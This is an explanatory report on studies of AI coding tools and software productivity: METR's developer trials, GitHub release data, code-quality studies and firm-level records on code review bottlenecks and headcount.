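Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The simple averages differed by 34%, but METR adjusted for difficulty because the tasks in the AI group happened to be a little harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

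Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for its output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

METR examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that experienced contributors never write down. Developers were too optimistic about when AI would help, so they used it when they would have been faster without it. METR found evidence against some other explanations, such as out-of-date models. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed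 down by about as much as newcomers.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this group, and say that their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. Their findings therefore conflict less with the Copilot trials than the headline numbers suggest. Microsoft's longer-serving developers also gained less than newer staff, and METR's participants had especially long experience with their projects. Some of the difference may also be due to measurement, since the Copilot trials counted pull requests and METR timed tasks.

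### Why developers felt faster than they were

Before starting, the developers in METR's trial forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that would take an hour without AI, they expected to need 46 minutes with it, actually needed 71, and afterwards believed they had needed 48.

Outside experts made less accurate predictions. Economists predicted a 39% time saving and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%, even though METR had described the participants and projects to them and offered money for accurate answers.

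The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly closely with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference that AI made. One possible reason is that AI makes work easier without making it quicker. Some developers told METR that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor, but METR lists this explanation among ten for which the evidence was unclear.

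*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with the same gap. Most participants preferred Copilot, although it improved neither their completion time nor their success rate. An employer that relies on its developers' impressions could therefore cut jobs because of a productivity gain that never happened, even if everyone involved is sincere.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

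METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

The table gives the change in time per task, with the confidence interval in brackets, and converts it into the number of tasks a developer could finish in an hour.

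| Group | Change in time per task | Equivalent change in tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | −16% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | +22% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | +4% |

The estimate for returning developers changed from a slowdown in the first trial to a speedup in the second. But both confidence intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR calls its data an unreliable signal of the tools' effect at the time.

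The main problem was that a growing share of developers refused to join the trial, even for pay, because they would have had to do about half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusal more common. Those who refused were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. Six of the 16 developers from the first trial are also missing, which weakens the comparison between the two.

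Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and that AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 70% on the other four. Across all ten, AI saves 34%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps most from a trial, the measured saving will be only 19%, even if every measurement is correct.

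Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned that way. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones, the measured average time without AI is too short, which understates AI's benefit.

Agents have made it hard to measure how long a task takes. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and fix something else during the 40 minutes it runs. One developer could record the ten minutes of attention and another the 50 minutes on the clock, so the measured time could be too low or too high.

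METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers were likely getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It describes its data as only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The direction seems right, since refusals and withheld tasks both hide gains. The true effects could still fall within a wide range, because the selection involved a minority of developers and tasks, but probably the ones where AI mattered most.

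METR is considering several new designs, including shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay and a return to giving everyone the same task. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop developers from picking tasks but make more of them refuse to join. Microsoft had a milder version of this problem in 2023, when it ended its Copilot trial because developers in the comparison group began asking for access. As the tools improve, fewer developers will agree to go without them, so researchers may find it hardest to measure AI's effect when it is largest.

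### Trials of coding agents

RDEL's newsletter summary *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes a small trial in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI gave 20 experienced Copilot users realistic tasks to do with Copilot and with OpenHands, an agent that All Hands AI develops. Participants completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, and successful users put in about half as much effort with the agent. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it only compares agents with autocomplete, the previous generation of tools.

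The largest study of agents at one company, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), did not use random assignment. It followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026, after the company offered them Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It estimates that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain did not fade over the four months, and it came on top of any gain from older versions of Copilot.

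But engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who had been opening at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had opened none. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for a company that sells one of the two tools. They acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers, and that earlier randomised field trials had conflicting results on whether AI increases the number of pull requests.

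A much larger randomised trial took place in August 2026. According to its entry in a public registry, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), Stanford researchers assigned 6,806 employees of an India-based IT services firm to work for a day with no AI, a weaker version of GitHub Copilot or a stronger one. The firm withdrew its employees' existing AI tools beforehand, which avoids METR's problem of people refusing to take part without AI. The entry gives no results.

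The design could help settle a dispute about which parts of the job AI can take over. Each participant gets half the tasks as exact specifications and the other half as transcripts of interviews in which a non-technical colleague explains what is needed. The researchers expect AI to help less with the transcripts. If so, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that working out what to build is hard to automate. If AI helps as much with both, that would strengthen Erdil and colleagues' case for expecting this work to be automated too.

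The trial also includes sales and marketing staff who cannot code. If they do well with AI, employers might give some programming to lower-paid staff, as Braverman would have predicted. But the results will tend to understate what AI can do, because the researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt.

In a longer trial, described in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who did not already use coding agents. Over six months, these social scientists started 14% more empirical projects than the comparison group but did not submit or post more papers.

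The trial was a fairly weak test of AI because many people in the comparison group used AI too. Among those given Claude Code, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the others. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper, so more papers may follow. Still, people who could write code faster started more work without finishing more of it, which a trial that timed only the coding would have missed.

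### What task time cannot show about output or jobs

METR measures the time a developer spends on a task, including corrections after code review, but not the time other people spend reviewing. If AI helps a developer write a longer pull request in less time, but a colleague takes longer to review it, the trial shows a gain even if the team has lost time overall. Company trials can also exaggerate the benefit to a team when only some of its members have AI. Those without it may have to review their colleagues' extra pull requests and so finish less of their own work, which widens the gap between the groups.

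By Amdahl's law, if tasks like METR's fill half of a developer's week, saving 18% of the time spent on them frees only 9% of the week. The developer may use that time to add features, test more thoroughly or finish earlier, and only some of this reaches customers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that coding gains at 718 firms did not fully carry over to output or employment. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern for releases on GitHub.

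Trials can still help test whether the productivity gains claimed in connection with layoffs are plausible. Block's remaining staff would have had to produce two thirds more to make up for its 40% cut. The most favourable end of METR's interval for returning developers, a 38% saving in time, corresponds to 61% more tasks an hour. That would fall short even if Block's employees did nothing but code. METR's figures are probably too low, so some developers may have gained more, but a whole company is unlikely to have done so.

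No trial so far could have measured the effect on jobs directly. Researchers randomise people or tasks inside a company whose headcount is already set, and most trials end before managers could adjust their hiring. Even a precise estimate of speed would not show whether the number of jobs would rise or fall. The headcount formula can illustrate this if the whole gain from the Copilot trials reached finished software and prices fell in step with costs. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, the trials' interval of 6% to 46% would mean between 3% and 17% fewer developers. With an elasticity of 2, it would mean between 6% and 46% more.

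## GitHub records: how much new code becomes released software

Most trials end when a developer finishes a task, before the code reaches users. Researchers can follow code further in GitHub's public records, which date each commit, pull request and release and link it to a developer or project. Demirer and colleagues used the records of more than 100,000 developers to measure how much of the extra work done with each kind of AI tool reached a release.

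### Finding the adopters and their matches

The researchers first established who had adopted which tool, and when. For autocomplete, they used Microsoft's records of people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when autocomplete was its only AI feature. For interactive agents, they used Microsoft's usage logs and searched public projects for CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts. Autonomous agents are easy to find because they leave identifying marks on the pull requests they open.

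The researchers paired each adopter with someone who had opened a pull request on the same date, or in the same week, a year earlier, and who had made a similar number of commits in the 11 weeks before. People often adopt a tool during a busy spell, and the pull request requirement helps separate the tool's effect from the effect of being busy. The researchers compared each developer's weekly output with that developer's own average before adoption. Their preferred estimates cover weeks 21 to 30, because output jumps in the first weeks while people experiment.

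### From lines of code to releases

Developers who adopted autocomplete made 36% more commits. Those who adopted interactive agents made 109% more, and autonomous agents added commits equal to 34% of a developer's earlier output. Added together and rounded, these give the paper's headline cumulative gains of 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents as well, and 180% with all three. With all three, the number of projects a developer works on in a week rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

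These totals are rough because the researchers added the gains of different people who adopted the tools in different years. The 30% for releases also includes only autocomplete and interactive agents. Autonomous agents cannot issue releases, and the researchers could not separate the agents' contribution to releases that people issued.

The table gives the change at each stage for each kind of tool. The last column is for Docker, which the researchers used as a check. Docker is a popular tool without AI that packages a program with everything it needs to run.

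| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +12% |

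With an interactive agent, a developer who used to change 1,000 lines a week in ten commits and open four pull requests would change about 8,400 lines in 21 commits and open six or seven pull requests. If her projects used to issue ten releases a year, they would now issue twelve.

Padding probably explains part of the drop after the first row, since agents tend to write longer code than people do, but it cannot explain the drop from commits to releases. The researchers also considered whether AI leads people to split the same work into more commits, which would inflate the count. They found that commits did not get smaller, and the figures above imply that their size grew about fourfold.

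Larger commits could mean releases are getting larger too, but the study would not detect that. It counts how many of the projects a developer has recently worked on issued a release that week, so a version with ten new features counts the same as one with a small fix. It also leaves out developers whose projects had issued no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. That leaves only about 12% of the agent adopters and excludes anyone who released a first program thanks to AI, so the 20% may understate how much agents help people release software.

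The average also weights each developer's percentage gain equally, so someone who rarely commits counts as much as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 20 to 22, their average gain is 105%, but their combined commits rise by only 19%. In the study, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

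An employer deciding how many developers to keep would want to know how much total output changed among people who code all the time, and these gains are small. Demirer and colleagues divided developers into tenths by their earlier output and compared total output within each. With interactive agents, the tenth with the most commits made 12% more commits, while the tenth with the most releases issued no more releases than before. These very active accounts may include people who already relied on scripts or other AI tools, but their output also looks the most like that of full-time developers.

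### How much of the gain comes from AI

These developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the researchers ran several checks on whether something else raised their output. Adopters and their matches followed the same trend in the 11 weeks before adoption. The effect on commits lasted for 30 weeks, whereas most of the burst of activity that comes with any new tool disappeared within about five.

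The researchers also looked at two tools without AI. People who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, made 14% more commits in weeks 21 to 30, a difference that could be due to chance. People who started using Docker made 23% more. Some of that increase may come from Docker itself making developers more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that a busy spell could add to their estimates. Subtracting those 23 percentage points from the 109% estimate for interactive agents leaves 86%.

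The same subtraction reduces the figures for releases much more. Docker users issued 12% more releases, compared with 20% for interactive agent users and 10% for autocomplete users. If the whole Docker effect came from busy spells, interactive agents would have raised releases by about 8%, and autocomplete not at all. The gap between agents and Docker could also be due to chance. Demirer and colleagues write that the Docker effects are much smaller than the AI effects at every stage, which is true of lines and commits for agents but not of releases. A gain of 8% would let an employer keep output steady with 7% fewer developers, compared with 17% fewer for a gain of 20%.

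The researchers found their autocomplete results consistent with the Copilot trials at Microsoft, Accenture and the anonymous manufacturer. They point to the 36% rise in commits on GitHub, but the trials counted pull requests, which rose by 26% in the trials and by 11% on GitHub. The trials' interval, from 6% to 46%, is wide enough to include both GitHub figures. Demirer and Musolff also worked on the trials, so they were comparing the results with their own earlier research.

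The timing of the gains is better evidence that AI caused them. Among people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect on commits fell and then levelled off while Anthropic's Opus 4 and 4.1 models were current, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The first users of Copilot's autocomplete showed no such rise in 2022, when the model behind it did not change. A busy spell among users would not explain a rise that followed a model's release, although a new model might also attract more ambitious projects.

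Claude Code users made 199% more commits and issued 29% more releases, while users of Copilot's interactive agent made 43% more commits and issued about as many releases as before. The study's results don't show whether this difference arose because Claude Code is the better tool or because it attracts more skilled developers.

### Where the estimate of 0.25 comes from

The bottleneck formula needs values for θ (dependence on the stage below) and σ (how easily extra code replaces human effort). Demirer and colleagues chose the values that best reproduce the autocomplete column of the table. They used autocomplete because it speeds up only code writing, so any gain at a later stage must have passed through the stages in between.

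The calculation starts from the measured gain in lines of code, a factor of 3.28, and applies the formula to predict the gain in files. It applies the formula again to that result to predict the gain in commits, and continues up to releases, with the same θ and σ each time. A computer searches for the values of θ and σ that bring the predictions closest to the measurements. The best fit is a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25.

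The shape of the decline determines σ. If σ were 1, each stage would keep the same proportion of the gain (in logarithms). Given gains of 228% for lines and 10% for releases, the gain for files would then be about 105%, but the measured gain is only 51%. Most of the loss happens at the first step, which is the pattern the formula gives when code cannot replace human effort.

The fitted formula gives the following gains. The last row shows what would happen if interactive agents only sped up the writing of code, as autocomplete does.

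| Gain at each stage | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, measured | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Autocomplete, formula | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Interactive agents, measured | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Interactive agents, formula | 58% | 32% | 20% | 13% | 9% |

With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, hardly more than the 9.1% the formula gives for autocomplete. If the model is right, the first generation of tools had already achieved almost all of the increase in releases possible from faster writing alone. Interactive agents exceeded the formula's predictions at every stage, by a factor of about three for files, commits and pull requests. The researchers conclude that agents also help with later work, such as preparing commits and describing changes for reviewers.

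This is the most important result for the replacement account, because it suggests that as the tools improve, the bottleneck moves towards releasing the software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a summary of the study from September 2026, reports that the researchers expect better AI to deal with the remaining bottlenecks.

The 0.25 estimate is much less certain than its frequent use in calculations suggests. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive. They fitted two numbers to five measurements, and assumed that turning lines into files works the same way as turning projects into releases. The measurements may also include some of the busy spells that the placebo tools revealed. Docker, which is not an AI tool, shows a similar steep drop from lines to files and a gentler one afterwards, so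 some of the pattern may come from how these counts behave whenever developers are busy.

### More apps, but no more use of them

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also collected monthly records from places where the public gets software: the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store (for browser extensions) and SourceForge (an older site for desktop programs). They left out apps by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled.

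Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month on Apple's store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, new apps fell from over 120,000 a month in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, but the increase began in 2024, before coding agents spread. There was no change on SourceForge, which the researchers attribute to developers there using less AI.

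Total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly level on Apple's and Google's stores and fell on Chrome's, where it had already been falling. Google and Chrome report downloads or users, but use on Apple's store had to be measured by the number of ratings. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and on Chrome's the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

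The researchers leave two explanations open. The extra apps may be poor or unfinished, because AI has made it easy to publish a program but not to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people have limited attention, and search rankings and recommendations can't show them every app.

The explanations have different consequences for jobs. If the apps are unfinished, there is more work for people who can finish them. If demand is limited by users' attention, making apps more cheaply will not sell many more of them, so higher productivity would mean fewer developers. This would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's point about consumer apps, but it would be little evidence about the software that companies build for themselves.

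Demirer and colleagues also argue that the new apps did not serve users' tastes better, because the share that found even a small audience fell. But the number that found one may still have risen. If the number of new Apple apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would have reached ten ratings. Some users may therefore have found an app that suited them better, without spending more time on apps overall. It is also early to judge, since a new app can take more than three months to find its users.

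### Whether experienced developers gain more

Daniotti et al. (2026), writing in *Science*, found much smaller gains, and among different people. They examined over 30 million commits to Python projects on GitHub by 160,097 developers in six countries from 2019 through 2024. They estimated how much of each developer's code AI had written, rather than identifying who had adopted a tool.

To do this, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell human-written code from AI-written code. The human examples were functions (self-contained blocks of code) written in 2018, before capable AI models existed. To make the AI examples, they had one model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The classifier scored 0.96 on new examples, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

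By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States. Researchers compared each American developer's work across quarters and found that going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The increase was 6.2% for experienced developers, but there was no statistically significant gain for people early in their careers, although they used AI more. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers. Experienced developers also started using more new combinations of software libraries, which suggests that AI helped them move into unfamiliar kinds of programming.

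Differences between the studies help explain why 3.6% is so far below the 36% that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete. The *Science* study measures the effect of using AI for part of one's code, while the other study measures everything that changed after a developer adopted the tool. The *Science* study's classifier also makes mistakes in estimating how much AI each person used, which push the estimated effect towards zero. Daniotti and co-authors report that correcting for this raises their estimates substantially. However, their figure could be too high if developers use more AI in busy quarters, because they have no comparison group of developers from an earlier year.

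The two studies are harder to reconcile on who gains. Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers, and Microsoft's Copilot trial found larger gains among junior staff, though chance could explain that difference. But the least active developers are not necessarily beginners, since a senior engineer who works on private code all day may make one public commit a month. Demirer and colleagues also searched for Claude Code users in the projects of people who had been on GitHub since before 2020, so that group includes few newcomers. Their study is better evidence of how gains vary with activity, while the *Science* study is better evidence of how they vary with experience.

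Daniotti and co-authors suggest that experienced developers understand AI's code and spot its mistakes more quickly. If so, an employer gains more by giving AI to senior staff, who might then take over work that beginners used to do. The study does not test this, and its data end before coding agents became common. An agent that finds its own mistakes might help beginners more than autocomplete and chat did.

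### What happens to the code afterwards

Two Carnegie Mellon University studies followed whole projects to see whether AI leaves behind code that is hard to maintain. Both used SonarQube, a program that checks code without running it. SonarQube warns of possible faults and security holes, and scores the code's cognitive complexity, which is how hard it is for a person to follow.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that had added configuration files for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month after adoption, the projects made 55% more commits and added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. These gains disappeared after two months, but static analysis warnings stayed about 30% higher and code complexity about 42% higher.

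Most of the extra warnings came from the larger amount of code. When the researchers allowed for project size, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, but the code was still about 9% more complex than that of comparable projects. A person who wrote as much code as quickly might have caused nearly as many warnings.

The researchers also found that code complexity and warnings slow a project down in later months. This effect cannot explain why the gain disappeared so quickly, because they estimate that complexity would have had to more than triple to cancel out Cursor's effect. They think it more likely that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain in speed persisted in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files.

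This may be why Demirer and colleagues found gains that lasted for 30 weeks. They followed people, who can move to another project or AI tool, while He and colleagues followed projects, where one contributor might have tried Cursor for a month. The Cursor study also compared those projects with others from the same period, where many developers probably used Copilot or ChatGPT. It therefore measures what Cursor added beyond the AI tools people already had.

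In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used almost the same method to study autonomous agents, and split projects by whether they already showed traces of an AI coding tool. In 401 projects without such traces, agents raised commits by 36% and lines added by 77%. In 167 projects with them, commits rose by 4% and lines added by 1%, and neither change was significant. In both groups, warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 35%.

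If later tools add little to earlier ones, the cumulative 180% in the GitHub study is too high, because it is based on the assumption that the gains from each generation add up. But the projects that already used AI were larger and more popular, and may have been slower to accept any new code. The researchers also had only 92 projects to compare them with, and the code in the projects that already used AI was more complex than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent arrived, which makes it harder to attribute all of the increase in complexity to agents.

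The Carnegie Mellon results look worse than those of the trial by Borg and colleagues, but each small program in that trial passed to a new developer only once, while agents worked on the Carnegie Mellon projects for months. The trial also measured how long people took to change the code, whereas SonarQube only estimates the difficulty from the code's structure, and some of its warnings are false alarms. Complexity scores were designed for human-written code, as He and colleagues note, and may be a poor guide to AI code that a machine can check. A high score would matter less if agents did most of the later maintenance, and more if a person had to step in when they failed.

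### What public records leave out

Most professional developers work on code that the public never sees. Using Microsoft's internal records from November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that their method had identified only 24% of the users of Copilot's autonomous agent. The rest used it entirely in private projects. About 73% of the identified users' activity with the agent was public, so the study represents them fairly well but represents other developers poorly. None of the three research groups could observe the systems that banks, retailers and governments build for themselves.

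Company code could turn out better or worse. He and colleagues point out that open-source contributors are often volunteers who can drop a tool when it annoys them, while a company can require its staff to keep using it. Companies are also more likely to insist on testing and review, which can catch bad code early but lengthen the queue of code waiting for approval.

None of these studies measures quality as a user would experience it, for example by counting crashes or security breaches. Demirer and colleagues infer quality from downloads and ratings, and Daniotti and co-authors leave it to future research. Release counts don't distinguish releases that fix serious faults from those that introduce them.

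The records are also old for such a fast-changing technology. The developers in the GitHub study had all adopted their tools by December 2025, and the estimates use no data after early February 2026, though the records run to March. The Cursor study ends in August 2025. The first users of Claude Code made many more commits after Opus 4.5 was released, and stronger models have come out since, so the gains in writing code are probably larger now. Whether the gain in releases has grown too depends on how much of the reviewing, testing and deciding the newer agents can do. App store records, which run to May 2026, show more new apps but still no rise in total app use.

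## Company records: output, code review and headcount at 718 firms

Public GitHub records leave out most of the code companies write and don't show whom they hired or let go. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard, obtained the internal records of hundreds of companies, so they could check whether AI led to more code, more finished software and fewer employees at the same firms.

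The records come from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track their engineering teams. Jellyfish combines staff lists, code archives such as GitHub, systems for assigning work such as Jira, calendars, and logs from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Chen and Stratton used about 300 million events, such as commits and meetings, involving 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Their August 2026 paper gives separate estimates for AI assistants (autocomplete and chat) and coding agents.

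Chen and Stratton use staggered difference-in-differences, comparing firms that adopted a tool early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. In their earlier analysis of assistants, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, they dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence. A firm can therefore count as an adopter when only some of its developers use the tool. If half of them use an agent and each writes 60% more code, the firm's average rises by 30%. Chen and Stratton think this is why the gains they found are at the low end of those in other studies.

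### More code, but little sign of more finished work

| Change after a firm adopts | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Jira issues resolved | no significant change | no significant change |
| Jira epics resolved | no significant change | no significant change |

A Jira issue is a piece of work, such as a bug to fix, that teams resolve once the code is running for users. An epic groups the issues that make up a project or feature. Counting issues and epics comes closer to measuring what customers receive than counting commits does.

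Resolved issues and epics rose slightly after adoption, but the increases were not statistically significant. For agents, Chen and Stratton can rule out a gain in output above 12%, so at most about 40% of the 30% gain in code led to more finished work, and possibly none of it did.

The result fits the smaller gains in releases that Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub. Their fitted formula implies that a 23% gain in pull requests leads to a gain of about 11% in releases, which come two stages later. The company data could not distinguish a gain of that size from zero, so they support only the conclusion that agents had not made these firms much more productive by early 2026.

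### How code review absorbed the gain

After firms adopted agents, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose 12 percentage points from 13%, and comments per pull request rose 35%. The average time between submitting and merging a pull request rose 49%, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which reproduces a report by Ars Technica.

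Suppose a company's developers opened 100 pull requests a week, and reviewers sent back 13. With the study's average changes, developers would open 123 and reviewers would send back about 31. Total comments would rise by 66%. Firms responded by having more people review code, raising the share of workers who did so by 14%. Even so, each reviewer would have 46% more comments to write if no one else helped.

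The 49% increase is in elapsed time, which includes time when nobody is looking at the code. A modest increase in volume can make that time much longer. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time in it is proportional to 1/(capacity − arrivals). If reviewers can handle 100 pull requests a week, a 23% rise in arrivals, from 60 to 74, increases the average time by 54%. The extra volume alone could therefore explain the longer wait, depending on how busy reviewers were before.

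Pull requests did not get significantly bigger, so their length does not explain why reviewers sent back a larger share of the code. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, infers that agents submit work that is less finished than people's was, and that hiring more reviewers would address the wrong problem. Chen and Stratton's model allows for poor drafts causing the bottleneck, in which case removing it would take better AI. But adding reviewers could still shorten the queue, because firms also have more pull requests to review.

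Companies may also have become stricter about code review. One company began requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code after such code caused outages, a junior engineer there told Chen and Stratton. Only one senior engineer could approve changes to the project, and that person reviewed the junior engineer's work about once a week. A rule like this slows down good code as well as bad. A company can drop such a rule much faster than it can train senior engineers, so how long the bottleneck lasts depends partly on how much of it comes from rules.

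Almost 80% of the firms in the study had used an AI code review tool by March 2026, but the tools were used on only 10.8% of pull requests. They wrote 23.3% of all review comments, so they commented heavily on the pull requests they did review.

AI-written comments may explain much of the 35% rise in comments. If the count includes them, and AI wrote almost none before firms adopted agents, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4%. But people must also have sent back more code. Chen and Stratton measured a rise of 12 percentage points in pull requests sent back, and AI tools would have added at most 10.8 points even if they had sent back every pull request they reviewed.

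### Why the headcount result still allows for real cuts

Chen and Stratton measured each firm's total employment by the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, and its engineering headcount by the number of engineers active on Jellyfish. They found no significant change in either after firms adopted assistants or agents. For agents, they can rule out falls of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in engineers.

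The headcount estimate for engineers is too imprecise to show whether AI has replaced any of them. It is consistent with a firm of 200 engineers losing 27 of them to AI. If that firm's output stayed the same, each remaining engineer would be producing about 16% more, which is within the 15% to 20% speedup that Amodei estimated in February 2026. Firms could therefore have used the whole gain to reduce staff instead of increasing output.

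The limit for all staff doesn't rule this out either. If the firm with 200 engineers has 1,000 employees, losing 27 engineers reduces its staff by 2.7%, which is just inside the limit. The limit is more informative for a company where half the staff are engineers, because cutting more than about 6% of them would exceed it unless the company hired other staff at the same time.

The effects that theory predicts are also too small for this test to detect. If output per engineer rose by 12%, the headcount formula gives 6% fewer engineers when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, and 12% more when it is 2. Raymond and Dillon estimated that Copilot cut technical hiring by about 16 people a quarter. If that continued for a year at firms with about 1,000 technical staff, roughly the average in their data, it would remove about 6% of those jobs. That would be a large effect on people looking for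 work, but it is less than half the fall that Chen and Stratton can rule out.

The average could also hide a fall in one age group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found such a gap among young workers in US payroll data.

The result weighs against the largest claims. If agents had made half of a firm's engineers unnecessary, and firms had acted on it, headcount would have fallen by far more than the range includes. But most of the firms had used agents for only a few months when the data ended, and a company that stops replacing people who leave might take years to shrink by 14%.

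### Whether early and late adopters were comparable

Chen and Stratton argue that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths, basing this on how large firms buy software. Someone gathers information, the security and legal teams approve the product, and a small group tests it. These steps take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

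That explains why two firms that start looking at the same time may finish months apart, but not why one of them started looking first. In Raymond and Dillon's data, firms that bought Copilot were already growing, and a simple comparison of adopters with other firms suggested that Copilot raised software engineering employment by 1.8%. Their method based on contract review dates instead showed a fall in technical hiring, of 29% in their paper and 36% (with an interval from 3% to 65%) in the slides for a July 2026 presentation. The slides put the fall for junior software engineers at 45%.

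If firms in the Jellyfish data adopted agents while they were growing faster than the others, the study would understate job losses. Suppose adopters' headcount would have grown 4% more than the others' without AI, but agents reduced it by the same amount. Chen and Stratton would then measure no effect. The study could also overstate job losses, because a company that is planning cuts may buy AI to help it manage with fewer people.

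Growth would inflate the measured gain in output, because a growing firm resolves more issues each month with or without AI. The true gain from agents could therefore be even smaller than the study found, which makes the finding that output barely rose more reliable than the finding that headcount did not fall.

Comparing AI users with non-users can greatly overstate AI's effect on output. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from GitClear, which analyses code for companies. Developers who used AI every day produced about four times as much code as those who did not, but only about 12% more than they themselves had a year earlier. GitClear's Bill Harding says even some of that 12% arises because stronger developers are more likely to use AI.

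All 718 firms are Jellyfish customers, and firms that pay to measure their engineers may manage them differently from other firms. Chen and Stratton say Jellyfish checked the paper only for confidential information. Jellyfish, which sells productivity software, would also have preferred a result more favorable to AI tools.

### Whether work items measure output

If AI led teams to take on bigger issues, counting issues would miss that gain. To check for this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average predicted time did not change after firms adopted AI.

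The check would miss some improvements. Two teams might resolve the same issue, "let customers pay by bank transfer", but one might also test the feature thoroughly and document it. In comments on an earlier version of the study, Jellyfish suggested that developers may use the time they save for tests, careful reviews and cleaning up old code. This work might later lead to fewer faults or faster changes, but it was too early for the study to measure much of that.

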